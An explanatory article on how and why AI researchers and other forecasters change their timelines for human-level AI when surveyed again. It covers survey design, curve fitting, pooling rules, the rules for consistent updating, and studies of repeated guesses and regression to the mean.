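# Do people revise their AI and technology timelines earlier or later when asked again?

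## What is being compared when people give a timeline twice

A timeline is a person's forecast of when a technology will reach some milestone, given as a date or as probabilities over dates. Researchers have surveyed specialists about when human-level artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive since the early 1970s, and readers often take the middle answer as a forecast. Researchers sometimes ask again, and whether the date moves earlier or later varies across their studies with the period, the wording and who answers.

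*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of AI researchers who had also been surveyed in 2016. The group's forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2062 to 2076, but with only 49 people the shift could be chance. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys that used new samples of researchers each time. Their forecast for the same milestone was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Other respondents in those surveys were asked about every occupation instead of every task, and their forecast moved more than two decades later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023.

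Groups also differ in how much they revise. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), people estimated the scale of AI's impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart. Superforecasters, who have strong records at prediction, raised their estimates about twice as much as AI experts did, and the public hardly moved. That question concerns the size of an effect, so it bears on dates only indirectly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), individual forecasters moved their dates for automated coding earlier by more than a year. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports only a slight further move earlier by August.

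Some of these differences are changes of mind. Others come from the definition, the arithmetic or the choice of people.

### The milestone and the question

The AI surveys mostly concern two milestones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when machines, with no human help, can do every task better than people and at lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point when people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both milestones, respondents should consider feasibility rather than adoption, and ignore work where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

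An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so one would expect the HLMI and FAOL dates to be close. But the two questions are framed differently. Only the HLMI respondents are told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL respondents first estimate when four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) will be automated, and think of an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Nobody has established how much of the gap between the two dates comes from this framing and how much from a distinction respondents draw between tasks and occupations.

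HLMI has also referred to other milestones. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues gave their new respondents an easier version, "human-level" machine intelligence, which requires machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses HLMI to mean superiority at every cognitive task, which leaves out physical work. An easier milestone should arrive sooner, so a reader who compares dates from two surveys may mistake a difference in definitions for a revision.

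For either milestone, researchers ask the question in one of two ways. In the fixed-years framing, respondents give the probability that the milestone will arrive within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For HLMI the last period is 40 years, a mistake in the first survey that later ones kept for consistency.) In the fixed-probabilities framing, they give the number of years until the milestone is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The two framings are logically equivalent, since both ask for points on the same probability curve, but people give later dates in the fixed-years framing. A comparison over time should therefore use the same framing for each person each time, or at least the same mix of framings in each sample.

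The median year is the year by which a forecaster gives a 50% chance that the milestone will have arrived. Respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing state it directly. If someone instead answers 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 60% within 40, we know only that their median falls between 20 and 40 years away. The calendar dates also shift between surveys, because "within 10 years" meant by 2026 in the 2016 survey and by 2033 in the 2023 one. Analysts therefore need a full curve for each respondent before they can compare two surveys.

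### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Researchers usually fit these with a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ. The density at t years from now is proportional to t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ), and the cumulative probability F(t) is the share of the area under the density curve up to t. A computer searches for the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the stated probabilities and F(t).

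A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass exactly through three points. For example, if a respondent answers 10% at 10 years, 50% at 30 years and 90% at 100 years, a curve with shape 1 and a scale of about 43 years passes almost exactly through the last two points but gives 21% at 10 years. Other parameter values distribute the error differently but never remove it. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that in the worst fits the curve matches two points and barely reflects the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance by 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. In such cases the poorly fitted point was always the 10% or the 90% one, so the curve still matched the respondent's median year. Using curves that pass through all three points barely changed the pooled result.

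The method works less well for people who think the milestone may never arrive, because every gamma curve eventually climbs to 100%. When respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing wrote "never", Grace and colleagues entered 100,000,000 years in the 2023 data. For 2022, they describe using the largest number that any other respondent gave. They report that the size of this ceiling made no difference to the analysis. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids the problem by asking its panelists first for the probability that the milestone arrives before 2100, and then for the year, supposing that it does. The second answer is a conditional date, so it is usually earlier than a median year in the sense used here. For example, a person who gives 70% before 2100, and 2060 as the midpoint if it happens, has put only 35% on arrival by 2060.

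### From many curves to one date

In most of these studies, the figure called the survey's median is a point on a pooled curve. For the surveys described in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the analysts average the probabilities that all the individual curves give for each calendar year, then find the year in which the average reaches 50%. Statisticians call this the linear opinion pool, a name that *Forecasting* (2020) traces to a 1961 paper by Stone. Zhang and colleagues instead took the median of everyone's shape values and, separately, the median of everyone's scale values, and drew a single gamma curve from the two. They cited evidence that this median-parameters method forecasts more accurately. It is also less affected by extreme answers.

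One could also average horizontally, by averaging the years at which each person's curve reaches a given probability, and repeating this for every probability. An example with three imaginary forecasters shows how much the choice matters. Each has a gamma curve with shape 1, and their medians are 10, 30 and 100 years ahead.

| Pooling rule | Years until 10% | Years until 50% | Years until 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
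| Average the probabilities | 3 | 28 | 181 |
| Median parameters | 5 | 30 | 100 |
| Average the years | 7 | 47 | 155 |

Averaging probabilities keeps the forecasters' disagreement in the pooled curve, which widens it at both ends. Research on combining forecasts does not settle which rule is best. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), averaged probabilities tend to be underconfident, and averaged quantiles (the horizontal method) are always sharper. But sharpness is a fault when the individual forecasters are already overconfident, and *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) treats the choice as an empirical matter for each application. For AI surveys, Adamczewski rules out the plain average of years because a few enormous answers dominate it. He uses the median, which gives the same curve across probabilities or across years, though he has very low confidence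 that it improves on averaging probabilities.

Analysts can compare surveys over time without settling which method of combining answers is best, as long as they use the same method for both surveys. Averaging the probabilities from the 2016 survey gives a date of 2061 for HLMI. Zhang and colleagues applied the median-parameters method to the same answers and got 2058.

### Dates and years remaining

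Suppose a group predicts in 2016 that a milestone will be reached in 2060, and in 2019 that it will be reached in 2063. The predicted date has moved three years later, but the milestone was 44 years away both times. Someone could correctly report either a delay or no change, depending on whether they compare the dates or the years remaining.

To keep the two apart, call the median year minus the year of asking the years remaining, and define

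slip rate = (second median year − first median year) ÷ (years between the two askings).

In the example, the slip rate is 3 ÷ 3 = 1. A slip rate of 0 means that the forecast date did not change, so the years remaining fell by the time elapsed. Between 0 and 1, the date moved later but the milestone still got closer. Above 1, the date moved later by more than the time elapsed, and a negative rate means that the date moved earlier. The benchmark for a perfectly consistent forecaster is slightly above 0, because their median year moves gradually later as time passes without the milestone.

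In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents answer in years from now, so they can easily produce a slip rate of 1 by accident. A person who thinks human-level AI is "about 40 years away" and writes 40 each time has moved the date later without meaning to.

Slip rates from surveys close together also need care, because chance affects them more. A five-year shift due to chance changes the rate by 5 if the surveys are one year apart, but by only 0.5 if they are ten years apart.

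### Why an answer changes

A second answer can differ from the first through noise, elapsed time, news or other people's views, and no one design separates all four.

Noise is variation with no reason behind it. Someone with no settled date in mind may write 30 years on Monday and 40 on Friday. To measure noise, researchers ask the same people again so soon that nothing relevant can have happened, and tell them nothing in between. Test-retest reliability is how closely the two sets of answers agree. It can make people's answers look more consistent than they are, since over a few days some people will remember what they wrote and repeat it.

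The effect of elapsed time is harder to isolate, because new information arrives as the years pass. But an analyst can calculate it from a person's first probability curve by removing the probability assigned to the years that have passed and rescaling the rest to add up to 100%. The new median is the year the person would give if they updated only on the milestone not having happened yet.

If that calculated shift and ordinary noise don't fully explain a matched panel's revision, the rest may be a response to news, such as a new system, a stalled research program, or a change in funding. But people also change their minds by thinking longer about the same facts. A clearer but narrower test is an experiment in which researchers give a randomly chosen half of the respondents a report on recent progress and compare their revisions with those of the other half.

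Delphi surveys let experts influence one another over several rounds. The experts answer, see a summary of the group's answers, and may then change their own. Movement towards the middle in the second round can look like influence, but extreme first answers would move inwards to some extent anyway, because noise was part of what made them extreme. Separating the two effects requires a comparison group that answers twice without seeing a summary.

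### The same people or new people

In a matched panel, researchers compare each person's second answer with their first, which shows whether people revise. In a repeated cross-section, they put the question to a new sample from the same population, such as people who published at that year's main machine-learning conferences. This shows whether the population's view has shifted, which can happen even if nobody revises their timeline.

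The median timeline in a field can change even if nobody changes their mind. If 60 of 100 researchers say 2070 and 40 say 2040, the median is 2070. If 50 newcomers then join and all say 2040, 90 of 150 researchers give the earlier date, and the median moves to 2040. The new median correctly describes what the field currently thinks, but the shift is not evidence that experts have learned something. This could happen in AI research because conference authorship changes from year to year.

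A panel avoids that problem but has others. People drop out, those who reply may not resemble those who don't, and the group becomes less like the current field each year. Panels also tend to be small, although comparing each person's two answers makes up for some of that. If answers have variance σ² in each survey, and a person's two answers correlate at r, the average change in a panel of n people has variance 2σ²(1 − r)/n. With two separate samples of n people, the variance is 2σ²/n. At r = 0.5, a panel of 49 measures the average change as precisely as two independent samples of 98 each.

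Real studies do not always separate the two designs cleanly. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed both a panel of earlier respondents and a new sample, but they asked the panel about high-level machine intelligence and the new sample about an easier milestone, human-level machine intelligence. A difference between the two groups could therefore come from the people, the question, or both. Repeated cross-sections can also include people who have been asked before. Grace and colleagues note that many researchers had already taken one of the earlier surveys.

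Even within a panel, the group's median date can move in the opposite direction from most members' dates. Suppose three people first answer 2040, 2050 and 2060, and later answer 2035, 2060 and 2055, in the same order. Two of the three have moved five years earlier, but the median has moved five years later, from 2050 to 2055.

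## How a consistent forecaster's date should move as time passes

A revision is evidence of a mistake only if a forecaster who made no mistakes would have revised differently. There is an exact rule for how such a forecaster's probability that a milestone arrives by a fixed date should behave, but no such rule for the median year, which drifts later at a rate that depends on the shape of the forecaster's probability distribution over arrival years.

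### The rule for a fixed date

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2060, and knows that important test results will come out next year. They think there is a 25% chance of strong results, which would raise their estimate to 80%, and a 75% chance of weak results, which would lower it to 40%. These numbers are consistent because 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%. If the forecaster said 60% today but still expected to move to 80% or 40% with the same probabilities, they would be contradicting themselves, because they would expect to lower their estimate by 10 points on average and could just as well lower it now.

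To state this generally, write π(t) for the forecaster's probability at time t, and s for anything they might learn before time t+1. By the law of total probability,

π(t) = Σ P(s) · P(arrival by the date | s),

where the sum runs over everything they might learn. After learning s, a consistent forecaster adopts P(arrival by the date | s) as their new probability. The right-hand side is therefore the expected value of π(t+1), and

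E[π(t+1) − π(t) | everything known at time t] = 0.

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. "Everything known at time t" includes the forecaster's own past revisions, so nobody can use them to predict the average size of the next one. If a forecaster's probability has risen three times in a row and they expect it to rise further on average, they should raise it today.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies this rule to fears about AI in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). Many people become much more worried each time a better model comes out. Carlsmith points out that someone who can foresee this reaction should probably be more worried already. A reader objected that some revisions are easy to predict. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance each year until 2050 and no chance after that, the probability that it will happen falls with every safe year.

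Carlsmith's rule and the reader's example are compatible, because the rule concerns the average revision. In the example, the forecaster can be 99% sure that next year's revision will be a small fall, but the 1% chance of a jump to certainty balances it. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* (2026), a post that tracks published forecasts, states the rule too strongly, as being unable to predict the direction of one's updates. A consistent forecaster can often predict the direction of a revision, but the possible revisions, weighted by their probabilities, must average zero.

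The rule also assumes that forecasters change their minds only by taking in evidence. The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that a predictable shift can be rational even so. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* describes and disputes one of his examples, in which a student who is undecided about whether guns increase safety is about to go to a liberal college and knows that people tend to leave such colleges with more liberal opinions. Dorst thinks the student can rationally stay at 50% while expecting their opinion to shift. On the standard theory, the student should either change their estimate now or regard the coming shift as something other than learning. A researcher who joins a company where everybody expects human-level AI soon faces the same choice.

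### Why the median year drifts later

The passage of time is itself evidence. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) illustrates this with a tourist who reaches a bus stop at 11:30 pm. There is a 60% chance that the bus still runs this late. If it does, it will come by midnight and is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals. At 11:30, the chance that the bus will come in any given interval is therefore 10%.

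As time passes, the tourist learns only that the bus hasn't come yet. At 11:35, the probability that it comes by midnight is 5/9, or about 56%. By 11:45 it is 3/7 (43%), and by 11:55 it is 1/5 (20%). The chance of a bus in the next five minutes rises from 10% at the start to 20% at 11:55. The tourist's median arrival time moves from 11:55 at the start to midnight at 11:40. After that there is no median, because the bus has probably stopped running.

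Falk and colleagues gave 61 students two problems of this kind, and none produced a correct set of probabilities. Only 12 correctly had the overall chance fall and the chance for the next interval rise. A common mistake was to leave the overall chance unchanged, as if it were a fixed property of the bus system. A forecaster who gives 50% by 2060 in one survey and repeats it ten uneventful years later may be making the same mistake.

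For a timeline, let S(t) be the probability, at the first asking, that the milestone is still missing after t years. The median m satisfies S(m) = 1/2. After u years without the milestone, the rescaled curve is S(t)/S(u), so the new median m′ satisfies

S(m′) = S(u)/2.

If the forecaster gave the event any chance of happening in the elapsed years, S(u) is below 1. S(m′) is then below 1/2, so m′ is later than m. How much later depends on the shape of the curve.

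Take three forecasters who all start with a median of 40 years, and who then see three years in which nothing relevant happens.

One forecaster spreads the probability evenly over the next 80 years, so S(t) = 1 − t/80 and the median is 40 years. After three years, S is 77/80. Half of that is 38.5/80, which S reaches at 41.5 years, so the median year has moved 1.5 years later.

Another forecaster thinks the milestone has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already, so S(t) = 2^(−t/40). If it still hasn't arrived when the forecaster is asked again after 3 years, the median moves from 40 to 43 years after the first asking, so the milestone is still 40 years away. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) calls this pattern "memoryless" in the extinction of species, where the chance of surviving a little longer doesn't depend on age.

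The last forecaster's curve, S(t) = 40/(40 + t), is heavy-tailed, which means it leaves a lot of probability on very long waits. After three years, S is 40/43. Half of that is 40/86, which the curve reaches at 46 years. The median has moved 6 years later and is now 43 years away instead of 40.

| Curve | Chance of arrival in the 3 years | New median (years from first asking) | Slip rate | Chance of arrival by year 40, after 3 uneventful years |
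|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 4% | 41.5 | 0.5 | 48% |
| Constant yearly chance | 5% | 43 | 1 | 47% |
| Heavy-tailed | 7% | 46 | 2 | 46% |

Someone who doesn't know how hard a problem is can reasonably expect a milestone to get further away as they wait, because each year of failure suggests that the problem is harder than they thought. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) derives the same kind of curve for how long technologies last. If a technology's expected remaining life is proportional to its current age, then lifetimes follow a heavy-tailed power law.

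Laplace's rule of succession leads to this curve too. The research group Epoch AI explains in *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) that the rule gives a chance of 1/(N + 2) that something happens next year if it hasn't happened in N years of trying. Counting from 1956, when AI research began, the rule gave a chance of 1/67, or about 1.5%, that AI as general as human intelligence would be built in 2022. Someone who applies the rule after 39 years of failure and multiplies the chances of failure in each of the next t years gets exactly 40/(40 + t).

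Tom Davidson's model, which Epoch AI's article explains, adds a setting for how firmly the forecaster believes in the initial yearly chance. If that chance is 1/100 and a hundred years pass without success, it falls to 1/200 at a weak setting, but only to 1/110 at a setting ten times as strong. The firmer the belief, the closer the yearly chance stays to constant and the closer the slip rate is to 1, meaning the forecast date moves about one year later for each year that passes.

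Slip rates can also be close to 0. When a forecaster is first asked, the median drifts at a rate equal to half the curve's density at that moment divided by its density at the median. A forecaster who thinks the technology is very unlikely to arrive in the next few years therefore learns very little when they pass without it. The median of a gamma curve with shape 2 and a median of 40 years moves only about 0.3 years later in three uneventful years. If the forecaster puts all the probability between 30 and 50 years from now, the median date doesn't move at all in that time. The 14-year move by Zhang and colleagues' panel between 2016 and 2019 was more than twice the drift of the heavy-tailed forecaster.

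### Small moves later, large moves earlier

The later moves in these examples don't break the rule for fixed dates, because they describe only the cases in which the milestone didn't arrive. When first asked, the constant-chance forecaster gives a 5% chance that the milestone arrives within the three years. If it does, the probability of arrival by year 40 rises from 50% to 100%. If it doesn't, which has a 95% chance, the probability falls to about 47%. Weighted by their chances, the two outcomes average 50%, as the rule requires.

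The same balance holds for the forecaster's expected year, which is the average of all possible arrival years weighted by their probabilities. It starts about 58 years away, later than the median because a few very long waits pull it up. There is a 95% chance that nothing happens and it moves 3 years later, and a 5% chance that it moves about 56 years earlier, which cancel out. The median year also moves 3 years later if nothing happens, but it can move only about 38.5 years earlier, so a consistent forecaster's median moves about 0.9 years later on average.

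In practice, forecasters usually get some warning before a milestone arrives. A breakthrough may show that it is close, and the date then moves much earlier. A group of consistent forecasters should therefore make many small moves later and a few large moves earlier. People often scoff at old forecasts by joking that some technologies are always the same number of years away. *Hope Function*, a forum post about Falk and colleagues' work, suggests that their arithmetic answers this joke, but the answer is only partial. A constant number of years remaining is consistent with a constant yearly chance, which doesn't help forecasters who claim that a milestone is getting steadily closer.

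### What would show bias

The probabilities forecasters give for events happening by fixed dates, collected across many independent questions, would be better evidence of bias. Some would rise and others would fall, but the average change should be close to zero. If the probabilities kept falling on average, the forecasters must have started too high, and if they kept rising, too low. An analyst has to include the questions on which the event happened, with a final probability of 100%, because omitting them would remove most of the upward jumps and leave only the small declines.

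Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, calls a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when the forecaster made it. Since forecasters know their own past revisions, a new revision to an efficient forecast should not correlate with earlier ones. Nordhaus tested this on successive forecasts of the same outcomes in macroeconomics, energy consumption and oil prices. The correlation was positive in 50 of 51 tests, meaning that a forecaster who had just raised a figure tended to raise it again.

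The likely reason is that forecasters take in news too slowly. In *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) examined about 1,200 revisions by four major forecasters and the consensus between 1978 and 1982. They concluded that news was slow to affect the forecasts, which fitted a reluctance to make large, rapid changes that might look inconsistent. They also saw possible signs that forecasters moved towards the consensus. If AI researchers behave in the same way, a breakthrough would move their dates earlier over several surveys instead of all at once.

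Random noise instead makes successive revisions negatively correlated, so slow reactions and noise can mask each other in the same data. They are even harder to separate in a short series, and AI surveys have few repeats. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) dealt with short series by pooling the revisions for different events into a single, more powerful test.

### How much should a probability move in total?

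Another test measures how much someone's probability moves in either direction. A person who changes their mind often should, on average, be getting closer to certainty. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, express this as an equation in which a consistent forecaster's expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. Uncertainty is π(1 − π), where π is the probability, so it is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%.

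The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single revision, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty comes to

(2π(t) − 1) · (π(t) − π(t+1)).

The forecaster already knows the first factor, and the second has an expected value of zero, so the product does too.

Augenblick and Rabin give an example with two coin tosses. Before the first toss, the probability of two heads is 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability falls to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

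In the 2019 draft of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Reporting errors could explain this only if they had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points at a probability of 50%, which the two considered implausible. The tendency was also a stable trait. Among people who made more forecasts than average, a person's excess movement in the first half of the year correlated at 0.71 with their excess movement in the second half. Prices in a large sports betting market moved only about 5% too much, and about 1% after Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades.

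Excess movement can come from overreacting to news or from giving too little weight to earlier beliefs. Nordhaus's seemingly contrary finding, that forecasters react too slowly, comes from forecasts of economic quantities, while Augenblick and Rabin studied volunteers who gave probabilities for political events. Neither result shows which mistake to expect from AI researchers, who answer a survey about a distant milestone once every few years.

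### One milestone, one history

Neither test can establish much from a single milestone. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election unless they make a gaffe, which has a small chance of happening on each day of a long campaign. If the politician never slips, a consistent observer's probability of a win rises a little every day, so the record looks like a one-way drift even though the observer has made no mistake. Similarly, a consistent observer's probability drifts down when a milestone keeps not arriving. Large swings are easier to judge. If a probability starts at 50%, its total movement by the time the answer is known should exceed 2.69 less than 5% of the time.

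A list of dates is even less informative than a list of probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values can be very likely for some consistent forecaster, because a small chance of an extreme outcome can balance almost any pattern. An analyst also needs to know how uncertain a person was to judge whether their expected year has moved too much, and a survey that publishes only a median year doesn't report that uncertainty.

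Even with fixed-date probabilities, a test needs many questions. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who start at 60% when they should start at 50% but revise correctly from then on. A check of whether the average revision was zero detected the error in 11% of simulations with 10 questions, 20% with 30 and 52% with 100. Their movement test almost never detected it, because it is designed to find faulty revisions, not bad starting points. AI surveys can ask about dozens of milestones, but these are far from independent, because one breakthrough can bring many of them closer.

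A group's median forecast can move in a predictable direction even when every member is consistent. Suppose everyone in a large group gives a 50% chance of arrival by 2060, and each person then looks into a different part of the evidence. Each has a 20% chance of finding something that raises their probability to 90%, and an 80% chance of finding nothing, which lowers it to 40%. These forecasts are consistent, since 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%. But even if the milestone is coming by 2060, only about 36% of the group will find something. The median probability will therefore almost certainly fall to 40%, whether or not the milestone arrives by then.

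Averaging the group's probabilities removes that problem, but others can remain. Suppose everyone in a group thinks the milestone has a constant chance of arriving each year, but half put the median at 10 years and half at 100 years. Their averaged curve reaches 50% after 26 years. If ten years pass without the milestone, each person correctly gives the same number of years remaining as before, so the group's date moves 10 years later. A single forecaster who started with the averaged curve would also have come to doubt the 10-year view, which gave a 50% chance that the milestone would already have arrived, so their date would move about 27 years later.

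## Repeated answers within one study, with and without other people's views

People also change their answers when neither elapsed time nor new evidence gives them a reason to. When researchers repeat a question without feedback, individual answers change a good deal, but the group's overall answer mostly stays the same. When people see the group's answers, as in a Delphi survey, their own answers become more similar, and sometimes the overall answer changes too.

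### Second guesses from the same person

In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight general-knowledge questions whose answers were percentages, such as the share of the world's airports that are in the United States. They then asked for a second, different guess at each question, immediately for one group of 255 people and three weeks later for another group of 173. In *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014), Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment with psychology students at the University of Leuven, having registered their analysis plan in advance.

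The table gives the mean squared error of the guesses, so lower is better. The last column can be calculated from the others, because the squared error of an average of two guesses equals the average of their squared errors minus a quarter of the squared gap between them.

| Experiment | People | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two | Typical gap between guesses (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
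| Vul and Pashler, immediate | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 | 19 |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 | 23 |
| Steegen and colleagues, immediate | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 | 16 |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 | 19 |

The second guess was less accurate than the first in all four groups, so people had apparently not looked up the answers or thought of better ones. Yet the average of the two guesses was more accurate than either one, because part of each error was random and averaging cancelled some of it. The average's error was 8% to 18% lower than the first guess's.

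Vul and Pashler found that averaging a person's two guesses helped more when they were made three weeks apart, perhaps because people had forgotten their first guess and had to think afresh. Steegen and colleagues did not find this when they compared the average with the first guess. Averaging reduced the error by 50 after three weeks and by 48 when the second guess was immediate. Compared with the second guess, averaging did help more after the delay in their study, but Vul and Pashler's data showed no significant difference on that comparison. It is therefore unclear how much a delay of a few weeks matters.

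The gaps of 16 to 23 percentage points probably overstate how much people change their answers on their own, because the instructions required a different answer. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, the psychologists Herzog and Hertwig (2009) let some participants repeat their first answers. They also asked for dates, which makes their experiment closer to a timeline survey. They had 101 students at the University of Basel estimate the years of 40 historical events from the 16th to the 19th century, such as the discovery of electricity. The students' first answers were typically off by about 131 years.

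Herzog and Hertwig then asked 51 of the students to estimate the dates again. They told the other 50 to assume that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and give an alternative. Averaging a student's two answers reduced the error by 0.3 percentage points for those who simply answered again and by 4.1 points for those who looked for reasons. Averaging a student's first answer with another student's would have reduced it by 7.1 points.

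A person's mistakes mostly persist from one answer to the next. Among the students who simply answered again, the two dates fell on opposite sides of the true date 7.9% of the time, compared with 17.6% for the first answers of two different students. Averaging a person's repeated answers can reduce random error but not an error they make both times.

The advantage of looking for reasons is less certain. White and Antonakis reanalyzed the same data in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments* and found that averaging reduced the typical error by 5.1 years in both groups. The students who simply answered again had repeated their first date 20% of the time, compared with less than 1% in the other group. Herzog and Hertwig had used each student's median improvement across the questions. An unchanged answer counts as zero improvement, and the median was zero for 29 of the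 51 students who simply answered again.

In their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) accepted that the advantage depends on how one measures accuracy. But they saw no reason to prefer a measure unaffected by unchanged answers, since people do hesitate to change their opinions. That hesitation is relevant to the study of revisions, because even with no reminder of their first answers, people gave exactly the same date a fifth of the time.

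### The second question can create a direction

The way a researcher asks for a second answer can also push it in a particular direction. *The Psychology of Second Guesses* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2021) reports nine experiments with 8,465 people. Most of the questions were about the habits and preferences of other survey respondents, such as how many owned an iPad, but some were about future basketball results and stock prices. The researchers asked a randomly chosen group whether their first guess had been too high or too low before asking them to guess again. The others made their second guess without being asked this question.

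People who answered the extra question were more likely to make a second guess more extreme than their first, in the same direction. This helped on the few questions whose correct answers were extreme. On the rest, it reduced the benefit of averaging, and sometimes the average was worse than the first guess.

Gaertig and Simmons explain how this could happen with an imaginary participant, Sally, whose guesses vary randomly around the correct answer. If Sally makes her second guess the same way as her first, an unusually high guess will probably be followed by a lower one, and the average of the two is closer to the correct answer than her first guess 64% of the time. If she instead starts from her first guess and picks a direction at random, the average is closer only 44% of the time.

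A timeline survey could have a similar problem. If researchers remind someone that they said 2060 and ask whether that now seems too early or too late, the person may make a revision they would not have made if asked afresh. Gaertig and Simmons did not test dates, so the size and direction of any such effect on timelines are unknown. But a panel study is easier to interpret if it repeats the original question without prompting people to correct their old answers.

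### How reliable is one answer?

Researchers often express test-retest reliability as the correlation between people's first and second answers. The correlation is 1 if people keep exactly the same positions relative to one another, and 0 if the first answers don't help predict the second.

A much larger set of repeated guesses comes from a Dutch casino chain. In the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, its visitors could guess the number of small objects in a container shaped like a champagne glass, for a share of €100,000. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed nearly 1.2 million guesses. About 60,000 people a year guessed more than once. The correlation between a person's two guesses was above 0.8 when they submitted both at the same time, and about 0.5 when several weeks passed between them.

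The immediate figure probably overstates how consistent people are, since they knew what they had just entered. The later figure may understate it, because players could talk to each other and develop better methods between guesses. They also chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed from those who did not.

Van Dolder and van den Assem also separated stable differences between people from random variation within each person, using a logarithmic scale because a few guesses were enormous. Among people who guessed many times, the stable differences had about twice the variance of this noise, which implies a reliability (the stable share of total variance) of about two-thirds.

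None of these experiments covers AI timelines or the date of any other future event. Answers about AI timelines may be steadier or less steady than a casino visitor's answers, depending on whether the person has thought about AI for years or has never considered the question. Zhang and colleagues' three-year panel and the Forecasting Research Institute's nine-month panel cannot settle this, because much relevant news arrived between survey rounds. A direct test would be to ask AI researchers for their timelines twice, a few weeks apart, and to repeat this in several periods in case important news arrives during one of them.

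### Regression to the mean

Even a fairly high reliability leaves room for large individual revisions. Assume that a group's average date is 2060, with a standard deviation of 20 years, and that the reliability is 0.7. Nothing happens before the group answers again, so the average and the standard deviation stay the same. If a person's first answer is x, the expected second answer is

2060 + 0.7 · (x − 2060).

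People who first said 2080 were 20 years later than the average. Their second answers will on average be 0.7 × 20 = 14 years later than it, at 2074, so they move 6 years earlier. Similarly, people who first said 2040 move on average 6 years later, to 2046. This is regression to the mean. For some people 2080 is a settled view, but others happened to give a late date that day and tend to return to their usual, earlier one when asked again.

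The total variance in this example is 20² = 400, and 30% of it, or 120, is noise. The difference between two answers contains the noise from both, so it has a variance of 240 and a standard deviation of about 15.5 years. If the noise follows a normal distribution, about half of the people will move their date by more than ten years without having learned anything. These moves mostly cancel out across a group. With 100 people, the change in the average date due to noise has a standard deviation of only about 1.5 years.

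Sorting people by their first answers can mislead an analyst. In the example, the half with later dates will appear to have moved earlier, and the half with earlier dates to have moved later. This doesn't show that sceptics noticed recent progress or that enthusiasts became disillusioned. The group's standard deviation is still 20 years, so it isn't approaching agreement either. As some people leave the extremes, others whose first answers were closer to the middle take their places.

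Sorting people by their second answer reverses the pattern. People who say 2080 the second time had said 2074 on average the first time, so people with late dates now appear to have moved later. The same data can therefore seem to show either convergence or polarization, depending on which answer the analyst sorts by. It is safer to compare each person's revision with the average of their two answers, because noise creates no correlation between them if the spread of answers is the same both times.

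Comparisons between groups can go wrong in the same way. Suppose experts give an average date of 2045 and the public an average of 2075, both with a reliability of 0.7. To compare them fairly, an analyst selects only the people in each group who said 2060. The selected experts' answers were 15 years later than their group's average, so noise alone would make their second answers 4.5 years earlier on average. The selected members of the public answered 15 years earlier than their group's average, so their second answers would be 4.5 years later. The matching therefore creates a nine-year difference in revisions even if neither group has learned anything.

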